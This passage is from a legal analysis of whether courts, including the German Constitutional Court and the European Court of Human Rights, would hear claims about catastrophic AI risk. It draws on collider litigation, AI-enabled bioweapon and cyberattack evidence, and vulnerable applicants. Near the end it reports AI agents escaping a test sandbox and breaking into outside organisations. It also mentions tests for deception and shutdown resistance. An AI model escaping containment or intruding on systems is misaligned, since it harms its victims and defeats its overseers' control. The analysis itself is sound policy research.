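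It is unclear how the rest of the application ended. The Court disposes of most hopeless applications in short, unpublished decisions, and may have done so here. The refusal of interim measures is little help to a future applicant, because the judges may have doubted the science, the applicants' victim status, or Austria's power to stop a machine it did not run. The size of the feared harm was evidently not enough to persuade them to intervene.

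### The lawsuit in Hawaii

Walter Wagner, a retired American radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, had sued several months earlier in the federal court in Hawaii that later heard Hunt's case. They relied on a US statute that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major projects. The US government had paid $531 million towards a collider that cost about $5.84 billion. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor held that the statute did not apply because this share was too small and the United States had too little influence over CERN, so she had no jurisdiction. She had already rejected an argument based on a European document about the precautionary principle, because the United States had not made it part of its own law.

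Gillmor did not decide whether the plaintiffs had standing, although the government had argued that they did not. Tan, writing for a US technology law review, describes the government's argument that Wagner's injury was not personal to him because the whole world would have to be destroyed for him to suffer it. In an appeal brief summarised by the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), a group of physicists that included two Nobel laureates also argued that there was no particularized injury. This is the most extreme form of the objection about generalized grievances. It would allow a person to sue over a danger to her street, but not if the same danger also threatened everywhere else.

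The appeals court ruled against Wagner on 24 August 2010 without adopting that argument. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that an injury requires "some credible threat of harm" and that Wagner had alleged only potential adverse consequences. The judges added that the US government did not control CERN, so the government's failure to write an environmental report could not cause the Earth's destruction. CERN was not a party, and an order against the government would not have stopped the collider. The ruling is unpublished and does not bind later courts, but Wagner's problems with causation and redressability closely resemble Hunt's.

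American judges sometimes stop a dangerous activity before it hurts anyone. Johnson gives the example of a 1946 case in which a railway, fearing landslides, tried to stop a coal company from removing the pillars that held up its mine. The trial judge refused, partly because he thought a landslide would kill people only through an unlikely coincidence, but the appeals court reversed him. The railway had a great advantage over Wagner, though, because the trial judge had accepted that the ground would quite probably slip. The main uncertainty was therefore about the damage rather than the mechanism.

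### The German sliding scale

A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, got further than the other claimants in making a court discuss catastrophic risk. An earlier Swiss lawsuit had failed because a treaty gives CERN immunity there, so she sued the German government in Germany instead. She argued that Germany, as a member of CERN, had to use its influence to keep the beams at energies that older accelerators had already reached. Otherwise, she thought, the planet might have less than five years left. The administrative courts refused to issue an urgent order, so she complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that they had violated her right to life and physical integrity under Article 2(2) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution.

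On 18 February 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) declined to accept her complaint (file number 2 BvR 2502/08). It did not reject the complaint as premature, even though her main lawsuit was unfinished, because the collider would probably reach the energy she feared before any final judgment, and if she was right she would then permanently lose her rights. Someone seeking an urgent order about an AI system could make the same argument.

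The court then said that the Basic Law, like the Convention, obliges the state to protect life, including from other people. In exceptional cases, a purely theoretical danger can count as an interference with the right to life. The greater the possible harm to life or health, the lower the probability at which the state must act. If many people could suffer serious harm, an early sign that the danger is developing is in principle enough to require action. If someone fears that a scientific project will have apocalyptic consequences, current scientific and technical knowledge must practically rule them out.

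If judges applied a rule like this by simply multiplying harm by probability, almost any story about the end of the world would outweigh an ordinary danger. A one-in-a-hundred chance of killing ten people amounts to 0.1 expected deaths, while a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 80. The American judge Richard Posner carried out a cost-benefit analysis of an earlier collider on Long Island and concluded that it was probably not worth the risk.

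The German court avoided this problem by asking what kind of possibility the claimant had described. The state must take suitable precautions if people can follow how a catastrophe might happen and scientists either discuss it or at least cannot completely rule it out. If the state is itself taking part in the dangerous activity, it must stop. A merely hypothetical chain of events, with no reasonable ground in accepted science, is only a residual risk, which citizens have to bear because nobody in a technological society can exclude every future harm with certainty.

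### Why the German complaint failed

The complaint failed because the claimant had not substantiated it. In the translation in *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), she had not offered "a coherent account" of how the collider would cause the disaster. She had demanded that the government refute the warnings about black holes by experiment, but the court replied that she first had to show there was a danger. If officials had to disprove every warning, they could not tell the ones worth investigating from mere prophecy.

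The judges also explained what makes a warning serious. The claimant must address the arguments against her at a technical level appropriate to the field, and she cannot rely on ideas that contradict the field's established knowledge. Some of this claimant's ideas, such as an "atto-quasar", had never appeared in a scientific publication, and by her own account nobody had worked them out even in outline. Her causal story must also be open to independent checking, because otherwise anyone could block a research project by inventing a catastrophe it might cause.

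Scientific opinion was so one-sided that it counted against her. Even the few scientists who thought a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had refuted their models, which rested on many uncertain assumptions. Most of the scientists who had studied the question thought those assumptions were impossible. The government could rely on established knowledge, and the BVerfG held that judges should not decide a scientific controversy in the government's place.

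The minority had a slightly better case than this implies. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga argued in August 2008 that the safety studies left a residual risk. Giddings and Mangano answered one of his two arguments within weeks but, by Johnson's account, never answered the other, about very small black holes. Johnson also shows that CERN's confidence grew as the findings moved up the organisation. Giddings and Mangano had found no risk "of any significance", the safety group found no conceivable danger, and a CERN committee then excluded any possibility of danger. Still, two physicists whose model Plaga had used for his first argument later co-wrote a paper disputing that the model led to disaster. The government had good reason to side with the majority.

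Finally, the size of the disaster could not make up for the missing explanation. The sliding scale lowers the probability that the claimant must show, but she must still show some conceivable connection between the activity and the harm. The court contrasted her case with its earlier decisions on nuclear power, where everybody agreed that radioactivity could kill and the dispute was about whether engineers could contain it.

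None of these reasons concerns the number of people in danger. German law requires a complainant to show that the state may be violating her own rights, directly and at present, so the court could easily have objected that everyone on Earth was in the same position, but it did not. It treated the large number of people at risk only as a reason for the state's duty to arise sooner. The judges did not decide whether any one person may complain of a threat to all of humanity, and did not need to, because the complaint had already failed. For the same reason, their remarks about apocalyptic harm are weaker authority than they would be if the complainant had won.

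### The evidence on AI

The collider's defenders could point to similar collisions that had already occurred in nature without causing a catastrophe. No comparable evidence exists for AI systems that outperform people at most tasks, so a court would have to rely on expert judgment, tests of existing systems and incidents such as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

Surveys show that AI researchers are far from a consensus on safety. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. Between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.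 Most also thought that good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, so the respondents were not generally opponents of AI.

Other forecasters are less worried. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, AI specialists gave a median estimate of 3 percent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave 0.38 percent and held to this after months of discussion with the specialists. A government could hardly describe even the lower risk, about one in 260, as practically excluded. Both estimates predate ChatGPT, so they are old for a field that has changed so quickly.

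Governments have also commissioned assessments. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose second edition appeared in February 2026. They found wide disagreement among experts about how likely humans are to lose control of AI, and they gave no probability. They judged that AI systems at the time were not capable enough to cause such a loss of control, though some relevant abilities were improving. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel to summarise the evidence on AI's risks and opportunities each year. The panel's existence doesn't prove that a catastrophe is likely, but it makes it harder to dismiss the subject as the worry of a few eccentrics, as many physicists dismissed the concerns of the collider's critics.

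The sharpest difference from the collider case is in what the developers themselves say. The people who built and wanted to run the collider insisted that it was safe, and Johnson quotes one of them calling its detractors "nuts". The leaders of several AI companies say that their own technology might be catastrophic. Some signed the 2023 statement on extinction and have also estimated the risk. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance that things go really badly at 25 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google in 2023, estimated in December 2024 that AI had a 10 to 20 percent chance of causing human extinction within thirty years. Courts tend to give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest. A sceptic would answer that advertising how powerful its products may become isn't clearly against an AI company's interest.

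Sceptics also object that these figures are not measurements. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that they are personal opinions expressed as numbers. An insurer can count past car accidents and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path, but there are no past extinctions caused by AI to count and no tested theory from which to calculate the chance of one. The survey supports some of this criticism. Only about 15 percent of the researchers contacted took part, small changes in wording changed the answers, and researchers who know how to build a neural network may not know how to forecast its effects on civilisation.

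This is a strong objection to telling a court that the risk is 5 percent, but a weaker one to telling it that the risk is real enough to need precautions, since an uncertain probability is not necessarily close to zero. The physicists used a tested theory and billions of years of observations to rule out a disaster. If nobody has comparable tools for AI, nobody can rule out an AI disaster with the same confidence.

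The safe use of today's models doesn't settle the question either. In August 2008 the CERN physicist John Ellis told colleagues that the way to end the argument was to get the collider working. Johnson pointed out that this would prove little, because a black hole might grow unnoticed inside the Earth for a long time. With AI, the worry is mainly about systems more capable than those already in use, so several years without a catastrophe would be only modest evidence about later systems.

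### Where AI fits in the German scheme

Catastrophic AI risk falls into the German category of possibilities that scientists discuss or cannot completely rule out. This is clearest for misuse, because the harmful uses are easy to describe and evaluators can test whether a model helps with them, as the evidence on biological and cyber attacks shows. Loss of control is more speculative, but researchers have published detailed accounts of how it might happen, others have criticised those accounts, and evaluators can test whether a system deceives its users or resists being switched off. The collider claimant had no comparable evidence. Extinction is the most speculative outcome, though a system that could escape control and kill millions of people would be hard to dismiss as a threat to everyone else.

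A government would probably rely on the court's warning that a theory doesn't become credible merely because nobody has disproved it. Some arguments for AI catastrophe have this weakness. If a claimant says that a superintelligent system would find some way to kill everyone that no human can imagine, nobody can check her claim. She would do better to choose one route to mass death and explain each step. She could submit test results for existing models and statements from experts with no stake in an AI company. She should also answer the sceptics directly, though the BVerfG would not require her to prove them wrong.

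If she got this far, the state would owe her suitable precautions, but not necessarily a ban. The court is unlikely to make Germany prohibit the most advanced AI. A literal reading of the requirement that science must practically exclude an apocalypse might lead to that result, because nobody can exclude one at present. But the court finds a breach only if the authorities have done nothing, or if their measures are wholly unsuitable or completely inadequate, and it leaves the assessment of disputed science largely to the government. Germany would point to the European Union's AI Act, which requires the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A claimant might argue that these rules are too weak to prevent a catastrophe, but she would have to show that they are almost useless.

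Her case would be stronger if the German state itself were developing or funding a dangerous system, because it would then have to refrain from the activity. However, the judges also said they would not let the duty to protect life make ambitious research impossible. Her case would be weaker if the system came from an American or Chinese company. The court left open how far Germany must protect people from an international organisation it belongs to, and Germany has even less influence over a laboratory in California.

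### What Strasbourg might do differently

The European Court of Human Rights has no equivalent of the German sliding scale for Article 2. Its test of a real and imminent risk requires the threat to be ascertainable. Survey figures from 0.38 to 10 percent, with no agreed method behind them, might be enough where the test is whether science can rule the danger out, but still fail the Court's test. An applicant could urge the Court to borrow the German approach and cite its own more flexible reading of imminence in *KlimaSeniorinnen*. The government would reply that climate scientists had measured the warming, and that the German judges had in any case rejected the complaint before them.

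The Court would also need evidence about the applicant herself. It rejected *Fliegenschnee and Others v. Austria* because the three individuals had not provided evidence that climate change affected them personally, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Inadmissibility decision concerning Austria* (2025). A survey of AI researchers cannot show that an applicant is personally affected. Even with enough evidence to satisfy the German court that the danger exists, a healthy applicant in Strasbourg would face the same difficulty as the teacher.

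For someone living in Germany, the Constitutional Court is probably the better place to make the argument, and she would have to go there first anyway. The Convention sets only a minimum, so German judges may protect life more generously than the Strasbourg court does. But she would need to prepare the scientific case thoroughly the first time, because the Strasbourg court is reluctant to replace a national court's findings of fact with its own. If the German judges found her warning incoherent, she would have great difficulty persuading the Strasbourg judges otherwise.

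## People at higher risk from an AI-enabled biological attack

A healthy applicant cannot show that catastrophic AI risk threatens her more than it threatens her neighbours. Some people could show that they are at higher risk from one kind of catastrophe, an outbreak of a pathogen made with the help of AI. Pandemics endanger everybody, but not equally, and a doctor can often explain in a letter why a particular patient would be especially likely to die in one.

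Covid-19 gives a rough idea of who would be at higher risk from a biological attack. Transplant recipients take drugs that weaken the immune system so that it does not attack the new organ. They died of Covid-19 more often than the general population, and vaccines protected them less well. Care-home residents, who were frail and lived close together, accounted for about 40 percent of Covid-19 deaths up to early 2021 in 25 mostly rich countries, according to the OECD. Front-line health workers were usually healthy but were exposed to the virus more often. A study of about two million users of a symptom-tracking app in Britain and the United States found that these workers were at least three times as likely as other people to report a positive test.

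A deliberately made pathogen might not follow this pattern. The 1918 influenza did not; it killed unusually many healthy young adults. Doctors cannot certify that someone is vulnerable to a disease that does not exist yet, but it is a fair guess that a person who struggles with ordinary infections would do badly against a new one.

### How much AI adds to the danger

Leading developers have said they cannot rule out the danger. In May 2025 Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model with safeguards reserved for systems that might substantially help people with basic technical training obtain or make biological and similar weapons. The company had not established that the model could do this, but it could no longer rule this out. Two months later OpenAI classified its ChatGPT agent as "high" in biological capability, also as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system could help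 a novice cause severe harm.

Results from controlled studies are mixed. In a small trial by Anthropic, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that access to a language model raised novices' odds of writing a workable plan for a difficult virology task nearly fivefold. On a written test of practical virology that the nonprofit SecureBio helped develop, OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 percent, while expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions in their own specialities.

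Carrying out a plan is harder than writing one. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site put 153 novices in a laboratory and randomly gave some of them access to AI models, while the rest had only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the internet group completed the main sequence of tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In a later analysis of the pooled results, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.7 to 2.6, so the models may not have helped at all. Companies have since released much more capable models, so the trial is weak evidence of what the newer ones can do.

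The *International AI Safety Report* is similarly inconclusive. It notes that several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models could meaningfully help novices carry out a biological attack, but that attackers still face practical obstacles.

The most useful figures for a lawyer may come from a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about the risk of human-caused epidemics, accidental or deliberate, that kill more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3 percent a year. It rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match a team of top virologists on SecureBio's test, and fell back to 0.4 percent if governments and companies also adopted a package of safeguards. Most of the experts did not expect AI to reach that level before 2030, but o3 apparently already had. These estimates are opinions, and they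 include laboratory accidents. They still support the claim that governments could reduce the danger substantially by reasonable means, which is much of what an applicant has to prove about the state's fault, but they are less helpful in proving that an attack is close.

### The duty to protect people from killers

Someone would have to release the pathogen, so the case law on murders and terrorist attacks applies. But the *Osman* duty would seldom help, because it protects people whom the authorities can identify. The Osman family lost their own case. In *Osman v. The United Kingdom*, they argued before the European Court of Human Rights that the police had missed several chances to stop the teacher, for example by searching his home or detaining him under mental health law. The Court rejected the British government's argument that only gross negligence or wilful disregard would breach Article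 2, but it found that the family had not identified any "decisive stage" at which the police knew, or should have known, that their lives were at real and immediate risk. If the police could not be expected to foresee what an obsessed man already known to them would do, they can hardly be expected to pick out one dangerous user among the millions who talk to a chatbot.

The Court has since found breaches where the authorities could not have named the victims. In September 2004 terrorists seized a school in Beslan, in southern Russia, and more than 330 people died. Strasbourg Observers (2017), a blog about the Court, describes internal directives showing that officials expected a large hostage-taking at an educational establishment, in a particular border area, on 1 September. They had also seen three comparable attacks in the previous ten years. According to a legal summary on Lexploria,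 the Court concluded that there was a real and immediate risk to "the potential target population". In *Tagayeva and Others v. Russia* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the police need some freedom to choose their tactics against terrorists, but held that their steps must be reasonably capable of preventing or reducing the known risk, and that Russia had failed to take such steps.

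*Tagayeva* would be a strong precedent if a government learned that a group was using AI to prepare an attack on a particular city. A general warning that AI might help someone make a pathogen is much less specific than a warning that gives the type of target, the area and the day.

*Kotilainen* comes closer, because the Finnish police had no comparable warning and had seen only the student's videos and cryptic messages online. An officer interviewed him on 22 September 2008 and let him keep his pistol, and the next morning he killed ten people at his college. The European Court of Human Rights agreed with the Finnish courts that the shooting was not reasonably foreseeable, so the police had no duty of personal protection towards the victims or anyone else at the college. But the Court held that Finland had still breached Article 2, because guns are so dangerous that the authorities must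 act when they learn of facts that raise concrete suspicions about a person's fitness to have one. It added that the police could easily have taken the pistol as a precaution, since Finnish law set a low threshold for this and doing so would not have interfered much with anyone's Convention rights.

An applicant could argue that a highly capable AI model is like a gun, and that the state should require safeguards without waiting for evidence of a plot. If a developer tells the authorities that it cannot rule out biological misuse, they should arguably act. The comparison has weaknesses. Nobody disputes that a pistol can kill, whereas the evidence on AI's dangers is mixed. Finland already had licensing rules and failed to apply them properly, while a complaint about AI would often be that adequate rules do not exist. Keeping a model off the market would also affect a company's business and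 perhaps millions of users, so the judges would have to weigh competing interests that hardly arose over one pistol. Requiring tests before release would be easier to defend than a ban.

In a partly dissenting opinion in *Kotilainen*, Judge Eicke argued that the majority had created a new duty with the benefit of hindsight. He said the earlier cases they relied on mostly concerned dangerous prisoners whom the state had let out. Judges who are reluctant to extend the duty to AI would probably start with his opinion.

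A larger problem for anyone who wants to sue before an attack is that the applicants in these cases sued afterwards. The European Court of Human Rights records that those in *Tagayeva* had been hostages, had suffered injuries or had relatives in the school. Those in *Kotilainen* were close relatives of the dead. If a fellow student had complained on the evening of 22 September that the police had left the gunman his pistol, she would have been right that the state was failing in its duty to protect the public. But that duty does not by itself make any member of the public a victim before an attack. On the Court's findings, nobody could have known that she or her college was in particular danger, so she would have struggled to show that the failure affected her more than anyone else in the town.

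The European Court of Human Rights sometimes examines a right-to-life complaint from someone who has not yet suffered harm. In its Article 2 guide, the Court gives the example of *R.R. and Others v Hungary* (2012), in which a family complained that the authorities had excluded them from a witness protection programme. It contrasts this with a 2015 case in which a Turkish politician, Selahattin Demirtaş, complained that a newspaper article had put his life at risk. Applicants must persuade the Court that there is a serious threat to their lives. The Hungarian family had a history that explained why someone might want to kill them in particular. A person with a weak immune system also has individual evidence, but it concerns her body rather than the attacker's intentions.

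### What medical evidence can prove

The European Court of Human Rights considered a complaint about France's response to Covid-19 from Renaud Le Mailloux, who said a serious illness had left him very fragile. In March 2020 a doctors' union and two individuals had asked France's highest administrative court to order the government to provide masks and mass testing, and to let doctors prescribe a disputed drug combination. Le Mailloux intervened in support. After the judge refused, he complained to the European Court that limits on tests, preventive measures and treatment violated the French population's right to life.

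In *Le Mailloux c. France* (2020), three judges of the European Court of Human Rights unanimously rejected the application. They accepted that states must take the measures needed to protect life, including in public health, but did not decide whether France had done so. Le Mailloux had only been an intervener in the French case, which was not enough to make him a direct victim. He also gave no information about his illness and did not explain how the government's alleged failures might affect his health. The judges concluded that he was challenging France's pandemic policy in general, which made his complaint an *actio popularis*, a claim brought on behalf of the public.

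The decision leaves open the possibility that a vulnerable person could complain about public health measures. The judges criticised Mr Le Mailloux for leaving out information that a better-prepared applicant could supply. But the virus was already spreading through France when he complained. An applicant who fears an AI-enabled attack would have to prove that the attack will happen, as well as that she is vulnerable to it.

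The judges also said that Mr Le Mailloux could challenge any refusal of care in the French courts. This remedy would do little for someone worried about an engineered pathogen, because a lawsuit about her hospital treatment would come too late to influence how the government regulates AI. She could perhaps ask the responsible ministry for a specific protective measure and, if it refused, challenge the refusal, which would at least give the courts a decision addressed to her.

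Other pandemic complaints failed for similar reasons. Adamowski (2026), in *Pandemic-Related Cases before the European Court of Human Rights*, finds that the Court dismissed many of them because the applicants were not victims and relied on abstract concern. A Romanian law professor, for example, complained about restrictions that applied to the whole population but did not explain how they affected him.

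Prisoners' complaints got further because the state controlled the conditions in which they might catch the virus. The European Court of Human Rights' factsheet *COVID-19 health crisis* (2024) describes two cases brought by prisoners with particular medical conditions. In *Fenech v Malta* (2022), a prisoner with one kidney complained that the authorities had not protected him adequately. The Court said that prisons should be able to separate the people at highest risk, but that he had not shown he was among the most vulnerable. In *Riela v Italy* (2023), the prisoner had diabetes, obesity, severe sleep apnoea and heart disease. His right-to-life complaint failed because he had not provided enough evidence that the authorities had failed to protect him from infection. The Court did find that Italy had violated a different right by giving him medical care too late. Applicants seem to need evidence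 of how their condition compares with other people's, and separate evidence of what the state did wrong.

The European Court of Human Rights' decision in *A.M. v. Poland and Other Applications* (2023) is the best guide to how the Court treats a medical risk that may never materialise. Eight women applied using a partly completed form that a campaign group had put online, adding a few sentences about themselves. When the government objected that they had proved nothing about their health, they still sent no medical records.

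The Court accepted that restrictions on abortion might affect a woman of child-bearing age, but said that the class of people who could claim to be victims "must necessarily be much narrower". It also noted that none of the women had argued that her age increased the risk of an abnormality.

Two other women made more specific claims in *K.B. and K.C. v. Poland* (2024), also at the European Court of Human Rights. One said that her partner had a chromosome abnormality and that her chance of a healthy pregnancy was below 50 percent. The other was pregnant at 38 and said that her age put her at increased risk. They had used the same form, again without medical evidence, and lost for the same reason. A 50 percent risk is far higher than any a claimant could show from AI, but the Court will not rely on an applicant's unsupported word.

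These decisions suggest that documents might have saved some of the Polish complaints, but they do not show that documents would save a complaint about AI. The Polish abortion restriction was certain, and the women lacked proof that they might need an abortion it prohibited. If an applicant with a serious illness complained about AI, her vulnerability would be certain, but the attack that would endanger her might never happen.

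### A transplant patient's complaint

In a hypothetical case, a 45-year-old woman has had a kidney transplant, and her government allows companies to release powerful AI models without checking whether they could help someone make a pathogen. She brings a case in the national courts in her own name, loses, and applies to the European Court of Human Rights. She submits her transplant records, a list of her medicines, test results showing that vaccines have little effect on her, and a letter from her consultant explaining how much more dangerous a serious epidemic would be for her than for other people her age. She has avoided the mistakes that Mr Le Mailloux and the Polish women made.

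A patient's risk of dying in an AI-enabled epidemic depends on both the chance that one occurs and the chance that it would kill her. Suppose an epidemic has a 1 percent chance of striking her country next year, and would kill one in a hundred healthy people but one in ten people with her condition. A healthy teacher then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in it, and the patient has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Her medical file proves this tenfold difference but has no bearing on the chance of an epidemic. If that chance were a hundred times smaller, she would still be ten times as likely to die as the teacher, but her own risk would be only 1 in 100,000.

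The Court's usual rule on future violations requires evidence that a violation is likely to affect the applicant personally, so both probabilities matter. The patient's weak immune system lets her answer the objection that she is no different from anyone else. But even on the generous assumption of a 1 percent chance, a 1 in 1,000 risk is hard to call likely, and her doctors cannot help her show a higher one. She would also struggle to show a real and imminent risk to life, because her condition makes an attack more dangerous to her but no more imminent.

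The high-exposure test for climate cases would suit the patient better if the Court applied it to AI, because it expressly takes the applicant's vulnerability into account. But the probability of the harm also counts, so she would still have to address how likely it is. The older women in the Swiss case could point to heatwaves that had already happened, while the patient's best evidence would be the forecasts and the developers' own statements, which a court may find too speculative.

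She would also have to show a pressing need for individual protection. Her government might offer her priority for new vaccines, preventive medicines and good masks, then argue that it had met that need without changing its rules on AI. She would have a good reply. Nobody can stockpile a medicine for an unknown pathogen, and her medical records support her claim that vaccines do not work well for her.

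The patient might argue that the state already violates her rights by leaving dangerous models unregulated, even if the consequences come later, so she need not show that harm is likely. *M.A. and Others v France* (2023), which the European Court of Human Rights lists as a related case in its summary on potential victims, gives this argument some support. France had made it a crime to buy sex, and the Court accepted that people who sold sex were victims because the law pushed them into clandestine, isolated work that exposed them to greater risks. They did not have to wait for someone to attack them. But the French law had already changed how they worked, while weak AI rules have probably not changed the patient's daily life. If she avoids crowded trains, she does so because of ordinary infections.

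Her claim also becomes weaker as the feared pathogen becomes more lethal. If a pathogen killed one in a hundred healthy people, she might be ten times as likely to die as they are. If it killed half of them, she could be at most twice as likely to die, and if it killed nearly everyone, her illness would make almost no difference. Medical vulnerability therefore distinguishes an applicant from other people most in a limited epidemic, and hardly at all in one that causes extinction.

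Care-home residents and health workers could make related claims. A resident of a public home could rely on cases in which the Court has required states to look after vulnerable people in their institutions. A nurse in a public hospital might cite *Ribcheva and Others v Bulgaria* (2021), which concerned an officer who died in a police operation. The Court held that a state must do what is reasonable to protect someone it sends into danger, though it found that Bulgaria had done so. These precedents mainly support demands for protective equipment, isolation rooms and enough staff, and would be less useful for getting a dangerous AI model taken off the market.

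The transplant patient probably has the strongest case of the three, because her evidence is the most specific to her. Under current case law, however, I expect her to lose because she could not show that an attack is likely enough.

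## People at higher risk from an AI-enabled cyberattack

Someone who depends on a hospital's computers would find it easier than the transplant patient to show that an attack is likely. Criminals attack hospitals every year, patients have died as a result, and officials say that AI-assisted attacks are increasing. It would be harder to connect these attacks with one large enough to count as a catastrophe.

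### Who depends on systems that attackers can reach

*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 59 studies of attacks on health services in 13 countries, along with accounts by patients and staff on Reddit. Some of the patients most at risk need treatment within minutes or hours, for example after a stroke, a cardiac arrest or a serious injury. Others can deteriorate quickly without digital equipment, such as the networked ventilators, infusion pumps and dialysis machines that intensive care units rely on heavily. Attacks also affect people at home, and some people with diabetes described on Reddit how they lost access to their glucose sensors.

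People who depend on rural hospitals are also at higher risk. One of the American studies in the review found that the nearest hospital still working normally was four to seven times farther away when the attacked hospital was rural.

A whole town may depend on one waterworks or one power network. In *Cannavacciuolo*, the Italian pollution case, the authorities had officially identified the applicants' municipalities as polluted, which helped their claim. If officials had identified a town's water system as vulnerable to attack, the town's residents could try the same argument. However, they would be arguing from an attack that might never happen, whereas the waste in Italy was already in the ground.

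### Deaths linked to attacks on hospitals

The best estimate of deaths comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), a study of ransomware, which is malicious software that locks an organisation's computers until the organisation pays a ransom. An earlier draft describes 74 attacks that affected 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021. The researchers matched the attacks with insurance records from Medicare, the public programme that mainly covers older people. A hospital under attack may turn ambulances away, which changes the mix of patients it treats, so the researchers looked at people who were already in hospital when the attack began. For the published version, they compared these hospitals with others attacked at least five weeks later.

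Deaths in hospital among these patients rose by 34 to 38 percent during a ransomware attack, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). If 3 in 100 would normally have died, about 4 in 100 died during an attack. Straw and colleagues cite the study's estimate of 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients in total, or about one a month.

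This is good evidence that ransomware kills people, but it does not identify them. On these figures, about three in four of the patients who died during an attack would have died anyway, so a widow could cite the study and still be unable to prove that the attack caused her husband's death. The European Court of Human Rights would not require that proof.

The evidence about neighbouring hospitals is mixed. The draft found that they took in most of the displaced patients and that their own death rates did not rise. But Pham and colleagues, whose study is in the review, found that survival with good brain function fell from 40 percent to 4.5 percent among people who had a cardiac arrest outside hospital and went to hospitals near one under attack. Both findings may be right, because cardiac arrests are a small part of a hospital's work, but this also means the second result may rest on only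 a few patients.

In May 2017 WannaCry, a self-spreading ransomware, hit hospitals across England. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found about 6 percent fewer admissions a day at infected hospitals but no difference in deaths, though it counted only deaths in emergency departments. A later study, *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, found that hospitals affected by WannaCry scored worse on an index of mortality for 2017. This is weak evidence that WannaCry raised mortality, because the attack lasted only days and hospitals with outdated computers may have had other problems.

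Krebs on Security (2019) describes a Vanderbilt University study that linked data breaches to up to 36 extra deaths per 10,000 heart attacks. However, official breach records include incidents as minor as a misplaced laptop, so the study is weak evidence about what happens when a hospital shuts down.

Linking an attack to a particular person's death is even harder. News outlets reported in 2020 that a woman in Germany had died after an attack delayed her emergency care, but prosecutors could not establish that the delay killed her. An American hospital settled a lawsuit over the death of a baby born during an attack, so no court decided what caused the death. The strongest case is from 2024, when criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. Straw and colleagues report 170 incidents of harm to patients and one confirmed death. The hospital concerned said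 that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several factors that contributed to that death.

All of these attacks took place in 2024 or earlier, before the AI-enabled attacks that officials now describe.

### Official warnings in late 2026

The British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that attackers are combining cheap AI models with hacking software written to test defences. This makes their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The NCSC also said that the attackers exploit no new weaknesses and that the tools give a typical attacker no new capability.

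US authorities describe a similar trend. The FBI's 5 December notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), uses the US administration's term for AI, "super intelligence". It reports that attackers have used AI since at least October against organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors around the world. Their tools automate much of a break-in, from exploring a network to stealing data. The notice names government and law enforcement among the targets, so a patient would still need evidence about hospitals to judge their own risk. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) adds that the US cybersecurity agency has responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, some of them on critical infrastructure.

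The NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC told organisations on 1 December to reassess their risk after two AI models solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test.

These warnings would help an applicant prove that the British authorities knew about the danger, because the government's own agency issued them. The people who need protection are also easier to identify than in a pandemic. Officials can inspect a hospital's computers, and the hospital can list its dialysis patients by name and appointment time. These patients are therefore closer to the identified individuals whom the *Osman* duty protects, although a general warning does not show that anyone is about to attack their particular hospital.

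### The AI agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face, apparently without any human choosing it as a target, as a criminal would. The intruder looked like an ordinary attacker, but SC Media UK reported that it was a group of agents that had escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for testing software. A few weeks later, Anthropic revealed that its own models had breached three organisations (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*).

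The known victims were organisations, and there is no sign that any patient was harmed. Even the access to an Australian healthcare database alleged in the California lawsuit is very different from shutting down a hospital ward.

Still, the incidents help a claimant explain why she is complaining about AI and not only about her hospital. A government, unlike a hospital, can control how a company tests its models. In *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*, Sabin (2026) reports that AI laboratories can no longer guarantee that their agents won't escape, and that researchers doubt better security controls alone would prevent another incident.

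### When survivors can complain

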